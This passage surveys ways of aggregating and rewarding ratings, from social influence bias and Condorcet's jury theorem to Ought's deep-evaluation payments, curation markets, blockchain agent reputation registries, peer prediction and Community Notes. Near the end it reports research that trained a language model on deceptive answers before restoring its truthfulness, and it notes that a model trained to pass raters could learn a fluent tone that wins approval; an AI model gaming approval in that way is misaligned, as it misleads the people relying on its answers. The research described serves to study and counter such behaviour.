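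An early vote can influence real voters, even though they don't calculate like this. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a randomized experiment on a social news site. The forum post *Meta: social influence bias and the karma system* says the researchers up-voted random comments and compared them with a control group. The extra vote made positive ratings 32% more likely, which would raise a 5% chance of an up-vote to 6.6%. Final ratings were 25% higher on average. Because the researchers chose the comments at random, their vote carried no information about quality. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that this influence makes ratings path-dependent, so a comment's score depends partly on how early voters happened to rate it.

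Negative votes didn't have the same effect, because users tended to correct them. The simple cascade model doesn't predict this difference, since it treats approval and disapproval alike. Users may have been more suspicious of an undeserved negative vote, or more willing to help someone who had received one. The experiment can't show that herding made the ratings less accurate, because many comments on a news site are opinions with no correct answer.

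Private ratings avoid this problem because someone who gives a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up usually can't see what anyone else thought of it. Raters may still agree for a bad reason, such as a flattering tone they all enjoyed, so privacy removes only one source of dependence between ratings.

Discussion can also produce agreement without improving accuracy. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) cites Lorenz and colleagues (2011) for the finding that social influence makes people's estimates converge without making them more accurate. Anyone who judged such a group's estimate by how closely its members agreed would become more confident in it, even though it was no more accurate than before.

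Fortuna and Bertalanič found much the same in AI models. They gave 15 fairly small models questions about quantities that people can only estimate. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%, whereas unbiased and independent answers would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. When the models saw one another's answers and revised their own, the spread of their estimates fell by 93%, but the error they shared on each question barely changed.

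A faulty answer key could also create the appearance of shared error here. The researchers flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the key, but removing them changed the shared error by only about 5%.

### Can both of Condorcet's conditions hold at once?

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can ever justifiably assume both competence and independence. In *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Dietrich (2008) argues that the usual defences of the two conditions rely on different meanings of "probability".

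His main example is a panel of judges who must convict or acquit. Across many trials, judges are right more often than not, which supports the assumption that they are competent. But all the judges in a trial see the same evidence. If an innocent defendant confesses to protect the real murderer, most of them will probably be wrong together. Their errors are therefore correlated across trials, so their judgments are not independent.

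One can restore independence by considering a single trial and holding fixed the confession and everything else that affects more than one judge. The remaining influences are private, such as which judge slept badly, and may well be independent. But competence now means that each judge is more likely than not to be right in this particular trial, and nobody can know that without knowing whether the evidence is misleading. Dietrich points out that finding this out may be harder than reaching the right verdict.

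Dietrich uses this distinction to explain an older disagreement. Several theorists, including John Rawls, held that discussion before a vote undermines independence. Jeremy Waldron and David Estlund replied that it need not, as long as each person votes alone. Dietrich argues that Waldron and Estlund are right about a single fixed problem and their opponents are right about a varied set of problems. This seems correct, but it does little to help defenders of the theorem, who need independence and competence to hold for the same set of problems.

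Suppose each voter has an 80% chance of being right on ordinary questions and a 20% chance on misleading ones, and one question in five is misleading. Each voter is then right 68% of the time overall. If their votes were independent, the majority of nine voters would be right 87% of the time, and the majority of a very large group would almost always be right. But the same questions mislead most voters, so the majority of nine is right only 79% of the time. The majority of a very large group is right 80% of the time, because it gets almost every ordinary question right and almost every misleading one wrong.

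Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a revised theorem that allows for this. It still assumes that votes are independent once everything that influences several voters is held fixed, but it replaces constant competence with a *tendency to competence*. Voters may do badly on some problems, provided that problems on which they have, say, an 80% chance of being right are at least as common as those on which they have a 20% chance. Larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off below 100%. The limit is the chance that the shared circumstances point toward the truth, plus half the chance that they point neither way.

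This theorem is more believable but less useful to someone looking at a single answer with ten thousand approvals. She would need to know how often questions of that kind mislead everyone, which she can't learn from the approvals. She can learn it from an answer key, at least for a class of questions. Kohli's 51 sentence pairs and Liu's unanimous science errors are estimates of how often a question misleads a whole panel of models. The theorem still assumes that all voters are equally competent on any given problem. If newcomers are much worse than existing members, adding them can make the majority less reliable, as the weak Llama agents did in Berti-Equille's panel.

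Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss a possible exception, in which each voter gathers their own new evidence. If each doctor ran a separate test on the same patient, and each test was more likely than not to be right, then with enough doctors the majority could in principle become as reliable as anyone liked. Dietrich and Spiekermann doubt that such evidence is ever fully independent, since a flaw in the testing method would affect every doctor's result. Approvals from users who have each run a program on their own data are closer to independent evidence than approvals from users who have all read the same explanation of it.

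## Paying and rating human and machine contributors by occasional deep checks

Ratings are easier to interpret once someone has carefully checked some of the rated work, but careful checks take a lot of effort. Ought, a research organization that set out to use machine learning to help people think, faced this problem when it planned to pay people for small contributions. Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards* gives the example of someone who has $100 to spend on improving a Wikipedia page and promises to reward whoever helps. A month later she finds about 500 edits. Some change a single character, some are major revisions, and some undo earlier edits.

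The average edit can earn only 20 cents. If judging an edit properly takes ten minutes of an expert's time at $30 an hour, each judgment costs $5, and judging all 500 would cost $2,500. Paying the same for every edit would lead people to split their work into tiny pieces, and paying by upvotes would lead them to write whatever voters like. Ought proposed using *deep evaluation*, a careful and costly check of a contribution's worth, on only a few contributions.

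### Dialog Markets

Ought needed such a method for a larger plan by Andreas Stuhlmüller. Ought's *Dialog Markets* describes a service where people ask questions such as "How can I find a better job?" and pledge money for help. The asker sees an ordinary chat, while people and programs edit a shared workspace behind it. The market divides the pledge among them according to how helpful each contribution was.

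In *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace* (2017), Stuhlmüller describes the workspace as an outline of notes that any helper can add to, rearrange or delete from. A note addressed to Alice goes to her as a message, and her reply appears beneath it. She never sees most of the other edits. Stuhlmüller hoped a model could learn from the helpers' edits and take over more of the work, but suspected the service might be useful even if only people contributed.

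Suppose the woman with the 52 answers pledges $5 for a question about a missed dose. A program looks up the leaflet for the tablets, a pharmacist adds a warning about her father's kidneys, and someone else deletes a misleading note. All three may have improved the answer, but she can't tell how much each helped. Programs would earn money on the same terms as people. A program that could predict its own reward would have a reason not to edit the workspace when its edit would probably do harm.

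### Paying a few contributors a lot

Ought's baseline method is to evaluate each contribution with probability ε. If the evaluator decides that a chosen contribution is worth *r*, its author receives *r*/ε. Everyone else receives nothing. The average payment is still correct:

average payment = ε × (r / ε) + (1 − ε) × 0 = r

The payer can make ε as small as she likes, so she can make the expected cost of checking as small as she likes too. But payments become much more erratic:

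standard deviation = r × √((1 − ε) / ε)

The table shows what happens to a contribution worth $1 if each check costs $5.

| Share checked | Payment if checked | Average payment | Standard deviation | Checking cost per contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $1 | $0 | $5.00 |
| 10% | $10 | $1 | $3.00 | $0.50 |
| 1% | $100 | $1 | $9.95 | $0.05 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1 | $31.61 | $0.005 |

Someone who makes 100 such contributions with 1% checking should earn $100 on average, but has a 37% chance of earning nothing. Few people would accept those terms for their main income.

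The payer takes a risk too. On the Wikipedia page, she would check about five edits for $25, but a major revision worth $40 would cost her $4,000 if it was selected for checking. She could reduce this risk by checking major revisions more often, as long as she fixed each edit's probability of being checked in advance and divided the edit's value by that probability. If she checked the $40 revision with probability one half, she would pay $80 for it when it was checked and nothing otherwise.

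Ought acknowledged that real contributors dislike such gambles. The baseline shows that cheap checking and correct incentives are compatible in principle. The practical problem is making payments less erratic without making them much less accurate. Paying full value would also leave the payer with no gain, since she would pay an average of $1 for $1 of help, plus the cost of the checks. Ought suggested that a fair payment lies between what the work is worth to the payer and what the effort costs the contributor.

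### Predicting what a deep evaluation would find

Ought's main refinement is to train a model on the contributions that someone has evaluated, then use it to predict the value of the rest. The model can use the author's identity and past rewards, other people's votes and star ratings, and the content itself. Contributors receive the exact amount if their work is evaluated and the predicted amount if it isn't. When a prediction is very uncertain, the payer can gather more information before paying.

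Payments become much steadier, but the incentive to do good work can almost disappear. Suppose a contributor spends an extra hour on an edit and makes it worth $1 more, in a way the model can't detect. If 1% of edits are checked, her average payment rises by one cent. She would earn more by spending the hour on improvements the model can detect.

A standard device from survey sampling, the difference estimator, would restore the full incentive. The payer gives everyone the predicted amount and, whenever she checks a contribution, adds a correction:

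correction = (r − prediction) / ε

If the model predicts 80 cents for a contribution worth $1, the author receives 80 cents, plus another $20 one time in 100. The average is again $1, but the standard deviation falls from $9.95 to $1.99. But corrections can also be negative. If the model had predicted $1.20, the author would owe $20 after a check, so the payer would have to ask for deposits.

In this scheme, approval affects payment only because it helps predict the result of a deep evaluation, whereas a preference model predicts approval itself, and developers then train the assistant to earn it. Suppose deep evaluations show that one voter upvotes 80% of helpful edits and 20% of useless ones, while another upvotes 60% of both. The first voter is four times as likely to upvote a helpful edit as a useless one, and the second is equally likely to upvote either, so only the first voter's upvotes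 should raise the predicted reward.

Deep evaluations therefore provide a standard for checking votes, which developers usually lack when they collect thumbs-ups. But learning about individual voters takes a lot of data. If evaluators check 1% of contributions, someone who has voted on 300 contributions will have voted on only about three of the checked ones. A model would learn almost nothing from five checks on one Wikipedia page, so the method suits a large site much better than a single project.

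Ought also proposed paying people for votes and guesses that improve the predictions. Suppose the model predicts a value of $2 for an edit, then raises this to $4 after a knowledgeable reader upvotes it. If a deep evaluation values the edit at $5, her vote reduced the error from $3 to $1, and the payer could reward her for that. Someone who later copied her vote would earn little, provided the model had learned that copied votes add no information. People would therefore have less incentive to follow the crowd.

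The payer may find it hard to price an edit even after studying it. Ought suggested asking her easier questions, such as whether one edit was more helpful than another or how much worse off she would be without a given edit, and using a statistical model to infer the price from her answers.

She could also use the market itself to decide how much to pay for a contribution, and pay the people and programs that help. Their contributions would need to be valued too, but the process dies out as long as each deep evaluation leads to fewer than one more on average. For example, if each evaluation attracts 20 contributions and the market deeply evaluates 1% of them, each evaluation leads to 0.2 further ones on average, for a total of 1.25 including the first.

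### Predicting or betting on a moderator's verdict

Online forums have a similar problem, because a careful moderator can't read everything. In *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, Christiano (2016) proposed *virtual moderation*, in which a trusted moderator judges a small number of comments and a model learns to predict those judgments, using readers' votes as evidence. The model then moderates the remaining comments. This scheme involves no payments, but votes have the same role as in Ought's scheme.

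An attacker could exploit what the model learns by creating ten accounts and having them vote in a fixed pattern on comments the moderator is sure to hide. Once the model associates that pattern with hidden comments, he could use the same pattern to hide a comment he dislikes. The moderator could correct the mistake by reviewing that comment, but she reviews very few.

In *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* (2018), the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin proposed using bets instead of a model. In his *curation market*, an upvote is a bet that a moderator called Doug would accept a post, and a downvote is a bet that he would reject it. Readers' software can hide posts that have more money bet against them than for them. Doug looks at fewer than one post in 10,000, perhaps a day or two later. If he judges a post, the losers pay the winners at even odds. Otherwise, everyone gets their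 money back.

Only matched bets count. If people bet 40 units of the cryptocurrency ether for a post and 30 against, each supporter risks 0.75 of every unit they bet. A voter in this market is forecasting Doug's opinion of the post, not reporting whether she likes it, and she loses money if she forecasts badly.

The incentive is weak, however, because Buterin doesn't increase the payments to make up for the rare checks. If Doug judges one post in 10,000 at random, a fully matched $1 bet that is certain to win if judged earns a hundredth of a cent on average. Buterin suggested that Doug could instead make each post's chance of being judged proportional to the money bet on it.

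A reader asked why anyone would bet in favor of obvious spam. Buterin replied that spammers would, to keep their message visible longer, and that their losses would go to the people who bet against them. He conceded that the market needs some manipulation to succeed, since otherwise nobody would have a reason to vote spam down. Someone who tried the idea on a Reddit forum about Ethereum foresaw the same difficulty, since most bets against spam would go unopposed and earn nothing but still cost money to place.

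Buterin recommended such markets only for removing clear spam and fraud. On matters of taste, he thought a vote should show what the community thinks rather than what it expects a moderator to think. He also warned that Doug could bet on his own verdicts, and preferred a group that decides by open voting because its members would find it harder to collude.

*Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions* (Dai, 2016) suggested combining Christiano's proposal with an earlier version of Buterin's. A model would set the opening odds, people could bet against it when they saw a mistake, and moderators would review the comments that caused the most disagreement. Anyone posting a comment would also have to bet that moderators would approve it, which would make the attack with ten accounts more expensive. But disputed comments are not a random sample, and a model trained only on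 them could misjudge ordinary ones, so moderators would still need to check some comments at random.

### Gaming, shared credit and mistaken evaluators

Once contributors know what predicts a high reward, they will imitate it. Ought illustrates this form of Goodhart's law with a news site where long comments tend to be the best. If the site pays for length, it will soon get long, bad comments. Ought replied that the model can keep learning from new evaluations, and that paying for informative votes gives voters a reason to keep them informative. This works only if the model learns faster than contributors adapt. If the site checked 1% of comments, it would receive about 100 padded comments for each one it evaluated.

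The difference estimator protects better against padding on average. Padding a comment may raise its predicted worth by 40 cents, but it also lowers the correction after a deep check by $40, and a 1% chance of that loss cancels the gain. This protection fails if the contributor can abandon her account whenever she owes money.

Shared work causes a different problem. Suppose one person adds a table to the Wikipedia page and another adds the explanation that makes it readable. Together the edits are worth $10, but neither is worth anything alone. If the payer pays for each edit what she would lose without it, she will pay $10 for each, or $20 in total. If two people report the same error, she would lose nothing by ignoring one of the reports, so she will pay neither person.

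Ought suggested showing evaluators the edits before and after the one they are judging, because a deletion may be vandalism or the start of a rewrite. Contributors could also group their edits into meaningful pieces and explain them, and the payer could value a whole group before dividing the money within it. These measures help with obvious cases such as the table and its explanation, where an equal split seems fair, but with 500 overlapping edits there may be no obviously right division.

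The most serious objection is that payments and ratings all depend on the evaluators' judgment. Random errors do limited harm, since contributors still receive the right amount on average. But if evaluators consistently overvalue fluent writing by 20%, the model will learn to do the same, and contributors will learn to write fluently. More evaluations by the same people would only reproduce the bias more precisely. Peer prediction and X's Community Notes try to avoid this dependence by comparing raters with one another.

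By 2019 Ought had turned from markets to evaluation. Its *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, adapted from a talk that year, describes *factored evaluation*, which breaks a hard judgment into easier ones. In one example, two experts disagree about whether Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp, could have worked. The judge has not read the article they rely on. She asks a smaller question, such as how strong the best argument for one answer is, and the experts answer that too. A new judge, who sees only this question, chooses between their answers or breaks the question down again. Eventually a judge reaches a question simple enough to settle directly.

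Ought was testing this on people, using reading-comprehension questions because those have right answers. The talk doesn't report how often the judges succeeded. Errors could also accumulate. If a verdict depends on five judgments, each right 95% of the time with independent errors, all five will be right only about 77% of the time.

### Reputation registries for AI agents

AI agents now hire and pay one another, so their operators need a way to tell which agents do good work. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for recording evidence of this on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. The standard has an identity registry, a reputation registry where clients post scores, and a validation registry for independent checks, such as rerunning a job. It doesn't handle payments or pricing, according to Biometric Update's *No trust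 required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*.

The validation registry comes closest to Ought's deep evaluations. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined three blockchains from the system's launch in January 2026 to 13 May and found no confirmed deployment of this registry. The reputation registry had received more than 150,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
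|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of payment or a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had first received money from the same source. This test could also flag strangers who bought their first coins from the same exchange, so the shares may be too high. The ratings look suspicious for other reasons too. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers submitted all 29,444 ratings. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. Yulin Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found that one account had submitted 645 of the 980 ratings for the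 first 10,000 agents.

The scores are also easy to change because the registry's summary function uses a plain average and accepts numbers of almost any size. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, but one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Even if ratings were limited to 100, a single perfect rating would raise the average of the typical agent in the researchers' analysis to 90.

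An earlier version of the standard published by Ethereum limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required an agent to authorize each client's feedback. It warned that fake accounts could still inflate reputations, and left other services to work out which reviewers to trust. In the version that Xiong and colleagues studied, anyone except an agent's owner or operator can rate the agent, even without having used it.

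The registry therefore rewards popularity at best, and often only apparent popularity. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed average, limiting each reviewer's influence, and requiring evidence of a real transaction. These changes would make manipulation harder, but proof of payment shows only that a client used an agent. A client who can't tell whether a legal summary is correct can still pay for it and give it a score of 100.

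*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents Cairn, a platform that asks agents to back their ratings with evidence. It combines the ratings using a version of the Beta counting formula in which old ratings gradually lose weight. Chard tested it in simulations against lying, collusion and reviewers who disguise their intentions. Cairn comes closer to rewarding accuracy, provided the evidence shows that the work was correct, not just that it was done.

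### Paying the sources behind AI answers

AI companies also pay some of the publishers whose work their systems use. Rijo (2026), in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*, reports arrangements ranging from tiny fees per page to direct deals, mostly with the largest publishing groups, worth up to $50 million a year. According to Digiday's *A guide to Google's AI licensing programs for publishers*, Google's AI Contribution Pilot pays publishers when Google judges that their content "meaningfully contributed" to an AI answer.

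The Internet Licensing Collective, a publisher-led nonprofit, started in November 2026 with Yahoo's answer service Scout as its first customer. According to Digiday's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*, the collective keeps each customer's fees in a separate pool and divides them among the publishers whose content that customer uses. A medical publisher could therefore earn a large share of a small health service's fees instead of a tiny share of all customers' fees.

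| Arrangement | What determines payment | What it mainly rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Direct deals | Negotiation | Popularity and bargaining power |
| Fees per page | Number of pages accessed | Use |
| Internet Licensing Collective | How a paying AI product uses the content | Use |
| Google's AI Contribution Pilot | Google's estimate of the contribution to answers | Influence on answers, and accuracy only if the estimate captures it |

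Google's pilot, like Ought's proposal, tries to pay each source for how much it helped. But Google hasn't disclosed how it calculates payments, so publishers can't tell whether it checks the answers for accuracy. AdExchanger's *Putting A Price On Publisher Value* relays a report that some participants don't know what counts as a meaningful contribution and see their payments change from month to month without explanation. A formula based on influence could pay a website that supplies the wrong dose for a medicine more than one that supplies the right dose, unless someone checks the dose.

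Dividing credit is as hard here as it was on the Wikipedia page. Pachal (2026) argues in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* that publishers deserve to be paid for the whole library behind AI answers, not just for the articles that appear in them. That would support background reporting that few answers use directly, but it would also weaken the link between payment and the quality of each article.

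The pilot's payments are also too small to influence most publishers. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* first revealed the number of participants. One earns more than $1 million a year, while some smaller sites have received less than $1,000 over several months. Digiday reports that for several small and mid-sized publishers, the payments equal less than 0.1% of advertising revenue. Even if Google's formula rewarded accuracy perfectly, these publishers would gain much more from attracting readers than from correcting a wrong dose.

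## Rewarding honest judgments when there is no answer key

Deep evaluation works only if someone can eventually tell a good contribution from a bad one. When nobody can, or the truth will be known too late to matter, a payer can instead pay raters according to how their reports relate to other raters' reports. This is called *peer prediction*.

### Why paying for agreement fails

The obvious scheme, paying raters whenever they agree, can discourage honest ratings. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience with this seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one. If she earns money by matching the next buyer's rating, she will not report her bad experience.

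The paper's small numerical example about products applies equally well to AI answers. Suppose two raters read the same answer, which is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound answer looks right to 85% of raters, and a faulty one looks right to 45% because its mistake is easy to miss. Overall, an answer looks right to a rater 65% of the time.

A rater who spots an apparent mistake should be about 79% sure that the answer is faulty. But the other rater may well have missed the mistake, or there may be no mistake, so she should expect the other rater to say "looks right" with probability 54%. If she is paid for agreement, her best report is "looks right", even though she thinks the answer is probably wrong. If both raters reason this way, the payer gets two approvals for every answer and learns nothing about which answers are faulty.

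### Scoring a forecast instead

Miller and colleagues proposed using each rater's report to forecast what the other rater will say, then paying her according to how good the forecast was. The payer calculates the forecast, so she only has to say what she saw. In the example, the forecast probability that the other rater will say "looks right" is 71% if she reports "looks right" and 54% if she reports "looks wrong".

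One way to score the forecast is the logarithmic rule:

score = ln(probability the forecast gave to the other rater's actual report)

This is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning a forecaster gets the best score on average by giving her true probabilities. The scores are always negative, but the payer can add a constant to make the payments positive. The table shows what a rater can expect if the other rater is honest.

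| What the rater saw | Expected score if she reports "looks right" | Expected score if she reports "looks wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| The answer looks right | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| The answer looks wrong | −0.75 | −0.69 |

She does best by being honest in both cases. After spotting a mistake, she still thinks the other rater will probably approve, but a forecast of 71% would be too high. Honesty is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning nobody can gain by lying as long as everyone else tells the truth.

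The incentive is small, though. Someone who never reads the answers and always reports "looks right" can expect a score of about −0.656, compared with −0.632 for someone who reads them and reports honestly. Miller and colleagues point out that a payer can multiply all the scores to make effort worthwhile. If reading an answer costs a rater $1 of effort, each point would have to be worth about $42, and her payment would then vary by about $38 depending on what the other rater said. Averaging her score over several other raters would reduce that variation.

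### Everyone says yes

The same payments also support a dishonest equilibrium. If every rater says "looks right" without reading anything, a rater who joins in scores ln(0.71), or −0.34, every time. If she reports a mistake instead, she scores ln(0.54), or −0.62, so she has no reason to. The raters also all score higher this way than they would by being honest, which averages −0.63.

Changing the payment rule doesn't necessarily help. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, describe a simpler method called the *1/prior mechanism*, which pays raters more for agreeing on whichever report is rarer. With the numbers above and a scale of $10, two raters who both approve would get $3.50 each, two who both reject would get $6.50 each, and two who disagree would get nothing. A rater who saw a mistake can expect about $3.00 for reporting it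 and $1.90 for hiding it, so honesty is again an equilibrium. But honest raters average only about $2.70, less than the $3.50 each would get if both always approved or the $6.50 if both always rejected.

Freeman and colleagues addressed a problem in some online betting markets, where a panel of arbiters votes on whether an event happened and the arbiters may have bet on it themselves. The 1/prior mechanism deters some lies more than others. In the example, lying costs a rater $1.14 on average if the answer looked wrong to her but only 62 cents if it looked right. Freeman and colleagues would set the payments using the midpoint of the two forecasts (71% and 54%) instead of the overall rate of 65%, which makes lying cost 88 cents either way. An arbiter who stands to gain more than that from a lie could still profit, so the payments have to grow with the bets.

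The incentive also depends on how clear the question is. Freeman and colleagues contrast asking who won a basketball final with asking whether a presidential candidate lied in a debate. An arbiter who has looked up the score can be nearly certain what the others will report. An arbiter who thinks the candidate lied can't be that sure the others will say so, so her own view changes her forecast of their reports less, and the payments give her less reason to report it. Many judgments of AI answers are more like the debate question.

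Miller and colleagues suggest pairing raters at random after they have reported, looking for suspicious patterns, and bringing in an outside expert when one appears. Random pairing makes it harder for two friends to coordinate, but it doesn't stop raters from habitually approving everything, because they can do that without knowing who their partners are.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction in this form requires the payer to know how often sound and faulty answers look right to people. In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed a method that doesn't, the *Bayesian truth serum*. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Her score has two parts:

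score = ln(actual share giving her answer / predicted share giving her answer) + α × Σ actual share × ln(her predicted share / actual share)

The predicted share in the first part is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The sum in the second part runs over all possible answers, and α is a positive weight. The first part rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second part is zero if her prediction was exactly right and negative otherwise.

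Suppose 35% of people say that Philadelphia is not the capital of Pennsylvania and the predicted share is 25%. Everyone who gave that answer scores ln(35/25), or 0.34. Those who said it is the capital score ln(65/75), or −0.14. With α at 1, anyone who predicted that 90% would say it is the capital loses 0.23 for that prediction.

Honesty is rewarded because people treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone who holds an opinion will usually expect more people to share it than someone who doesn't. She should therefore expect her true answer to be more common than the group predicts. This reasoning depends on a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule, which real people do only roughly.

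With α at 1, the group's scores always add up to zero. If everyone says yes and predicts that everyone will, they all get nothing, so the group can't make money by agreeing on an answer, as it could under the earlier payment rules. Some members could still try to profit at the expense of the rest.

### The surprisingly popular answer

The same two questions can also help a group find the right answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. If 65% answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but people predicted that 75% would, then "no" gets 35% instead of the predicted 25%. The rule therefore picks "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg.

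The rule works here because people who know about Harrisburg also know that many others don't. They expect to be outnumbered, while those who say "yes" expect almost everyone to agree with them. Both groups therefore predict a large "yes" vote, but the actual "yes" vote is smaller than predicted because the informed minority votes "no".

Asking people how confident they are would not be enough to identify the right answer. Prelec and colleagues constructed two imaginary questions with different right answers but the same pattern of votes and confidence among ideal reasoners. In both, two-thirds vote "yes" with 67% confidence and one-third vote "no" with 83% confidence. But their predictions of the "yes" vote average about 81% on one question, so the rule picks "no", and about 42% on the other, so it picks "yes".

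Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. The capitals questions had the same form as the one about Philadelphia, which invites a particular mistake, so they probably suited the rule better than most questions. On the general-knowledge questions, people usually predicted that answers would split fairly evenly, so the rule had few chances to overturn the majority.

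The artworks show how a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and voting counted this shared knowledge once for each of them. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to classify a work as expensive from 50% to about 25%.

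### Predicting sport and elections

Later tests on future events were less impressive. In their corrigendum for *Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi reported that the rule, applied only to people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, had picked the winner in 170 of 256 American football games, not 174 as they had first calculated. A simple majority of the same people did slightly better.

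One game shows how the rule can go wrong. People expected 20% of the group to pick the Cleveland Browns over the Pittsburgh Steelers, and 22% did. The rule therefore chose the Browns, even though 78% of the group had picked the Steelers, and the Steelers won. A difference of two percentage points may be only noise, but the rule treats it the same as a large one.

*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered studies. The expert groups in the table are the people who did well on a football or politics knowledge test. The basketball group was mostly enthusiasts from online forums.

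| Predictions | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular rule |
|---|---|---|
| Football, everyone | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football, experts | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 2018 US elections, everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 2018 US elections, experts | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball | 65.9% | 67.3% |

Rutchick and colleagues conclude that the rule works best with knowledgeable people. That fits the theory, but the gains are small. Among the football experts, the rule got only two and a half more games right out of 216, counting ties as half. People who merely considered themselves experts on politics did worse with the rule (71.8%) than with a majority vote (77.3%). In all three studies, the statistical forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight beat the rule.

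The difference from the capitals questions is understandable. Someone who knows that the capital is Harrisburg can also tell that others don't know it. Nobody knows who will win next Sunday's game, so a person who picks the underdog and expects to be in the minority may be well informed, or may just enjoy backing underdogs.

### Community Notes

*Community Notes*, on X (formerly Twitter), compares raters in a different way. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful, an approach called *bridging*. X does not pay for the ratings.

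The core of the system is a model of how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The model estimates all the terms from these ratings alone, and X doesn't ask people about their politics. The model treats two people as having similar viewpoints if they tend to like the same notes. When a rater and a note lean the same way, the last term is positive and accounts for some of the approval. Note quality is the approval that remains. In the basic version of the rule, a note needs a quality score of at least 0.40.

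Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and each rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1. One side finds note A helpful 90% of the time and the other 10%. The model fits this with a quality of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.4 for the note, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1. Both sides find note B helpful 65% of the time, which gives it a quality of 0.45 and a viewpoint of zero, so X would publish B but not A.

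Now suppose 900 of the 1,000 people who rate note A are on the side that likes it. Its approval rises to 82%, well above B's 65%, but its quality is still 0.3. A party can't get its note published just by turning up in large numbers. (The real system also pulls extreme estimates toward zero, so its scores would be somewhat different.)

Published notes seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. Allen and colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA in 2024 that about 97% of a sample of 205 such notes were entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favourable case, because good sources are easy to find, and the figure doesn't cover the accurate notes that X never published.

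There may be many of those. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, looked at 283 misleading posts about the US election for which someone had written an accurate note. It found that X hadn't shown the note to all users on 74% of them. X had already sued the group, and the group chose the posts itself, so that share may not be typical. But bridging makes such omissions likely. If one side dislikes a true note because it is embarrassing, the note looks like note A. A note also has to wait for ratings from both sides while the post keeps spreading.

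AI could reduce the delay by drafting notes within minutes. In July 2025, X began a pilot in which AI systems could propose notes, with people still rating them. But raters may not be able to keep up with the number of drafts, and bridging may be weaker evidence that these notes are accurate. Bridging removes approval that comes from taking sides, but both sides might still approve a note for a bad reason, such as its fluent and reasonable tone. A model could learn that tone if a developer trained it to write notes that pass.

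### Language models as raters

Peer prediction suits language models in one respect, because a model can forecast another model's whole answer and not just a yes or a no. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used this to score models without an answer key. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how probable one model's answer is before and after reading another's:

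score = ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before reading)

If reading model A's answer raises the expert's probability for model B's answer from 20% to 30%, A scores ln(0.3 / 0.2), or 0.41. The idea is that a true and informative answer helps the expert predict what others will say, including their mistakes.

Qiu and colleagues first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, but using it as a forecaster worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly.

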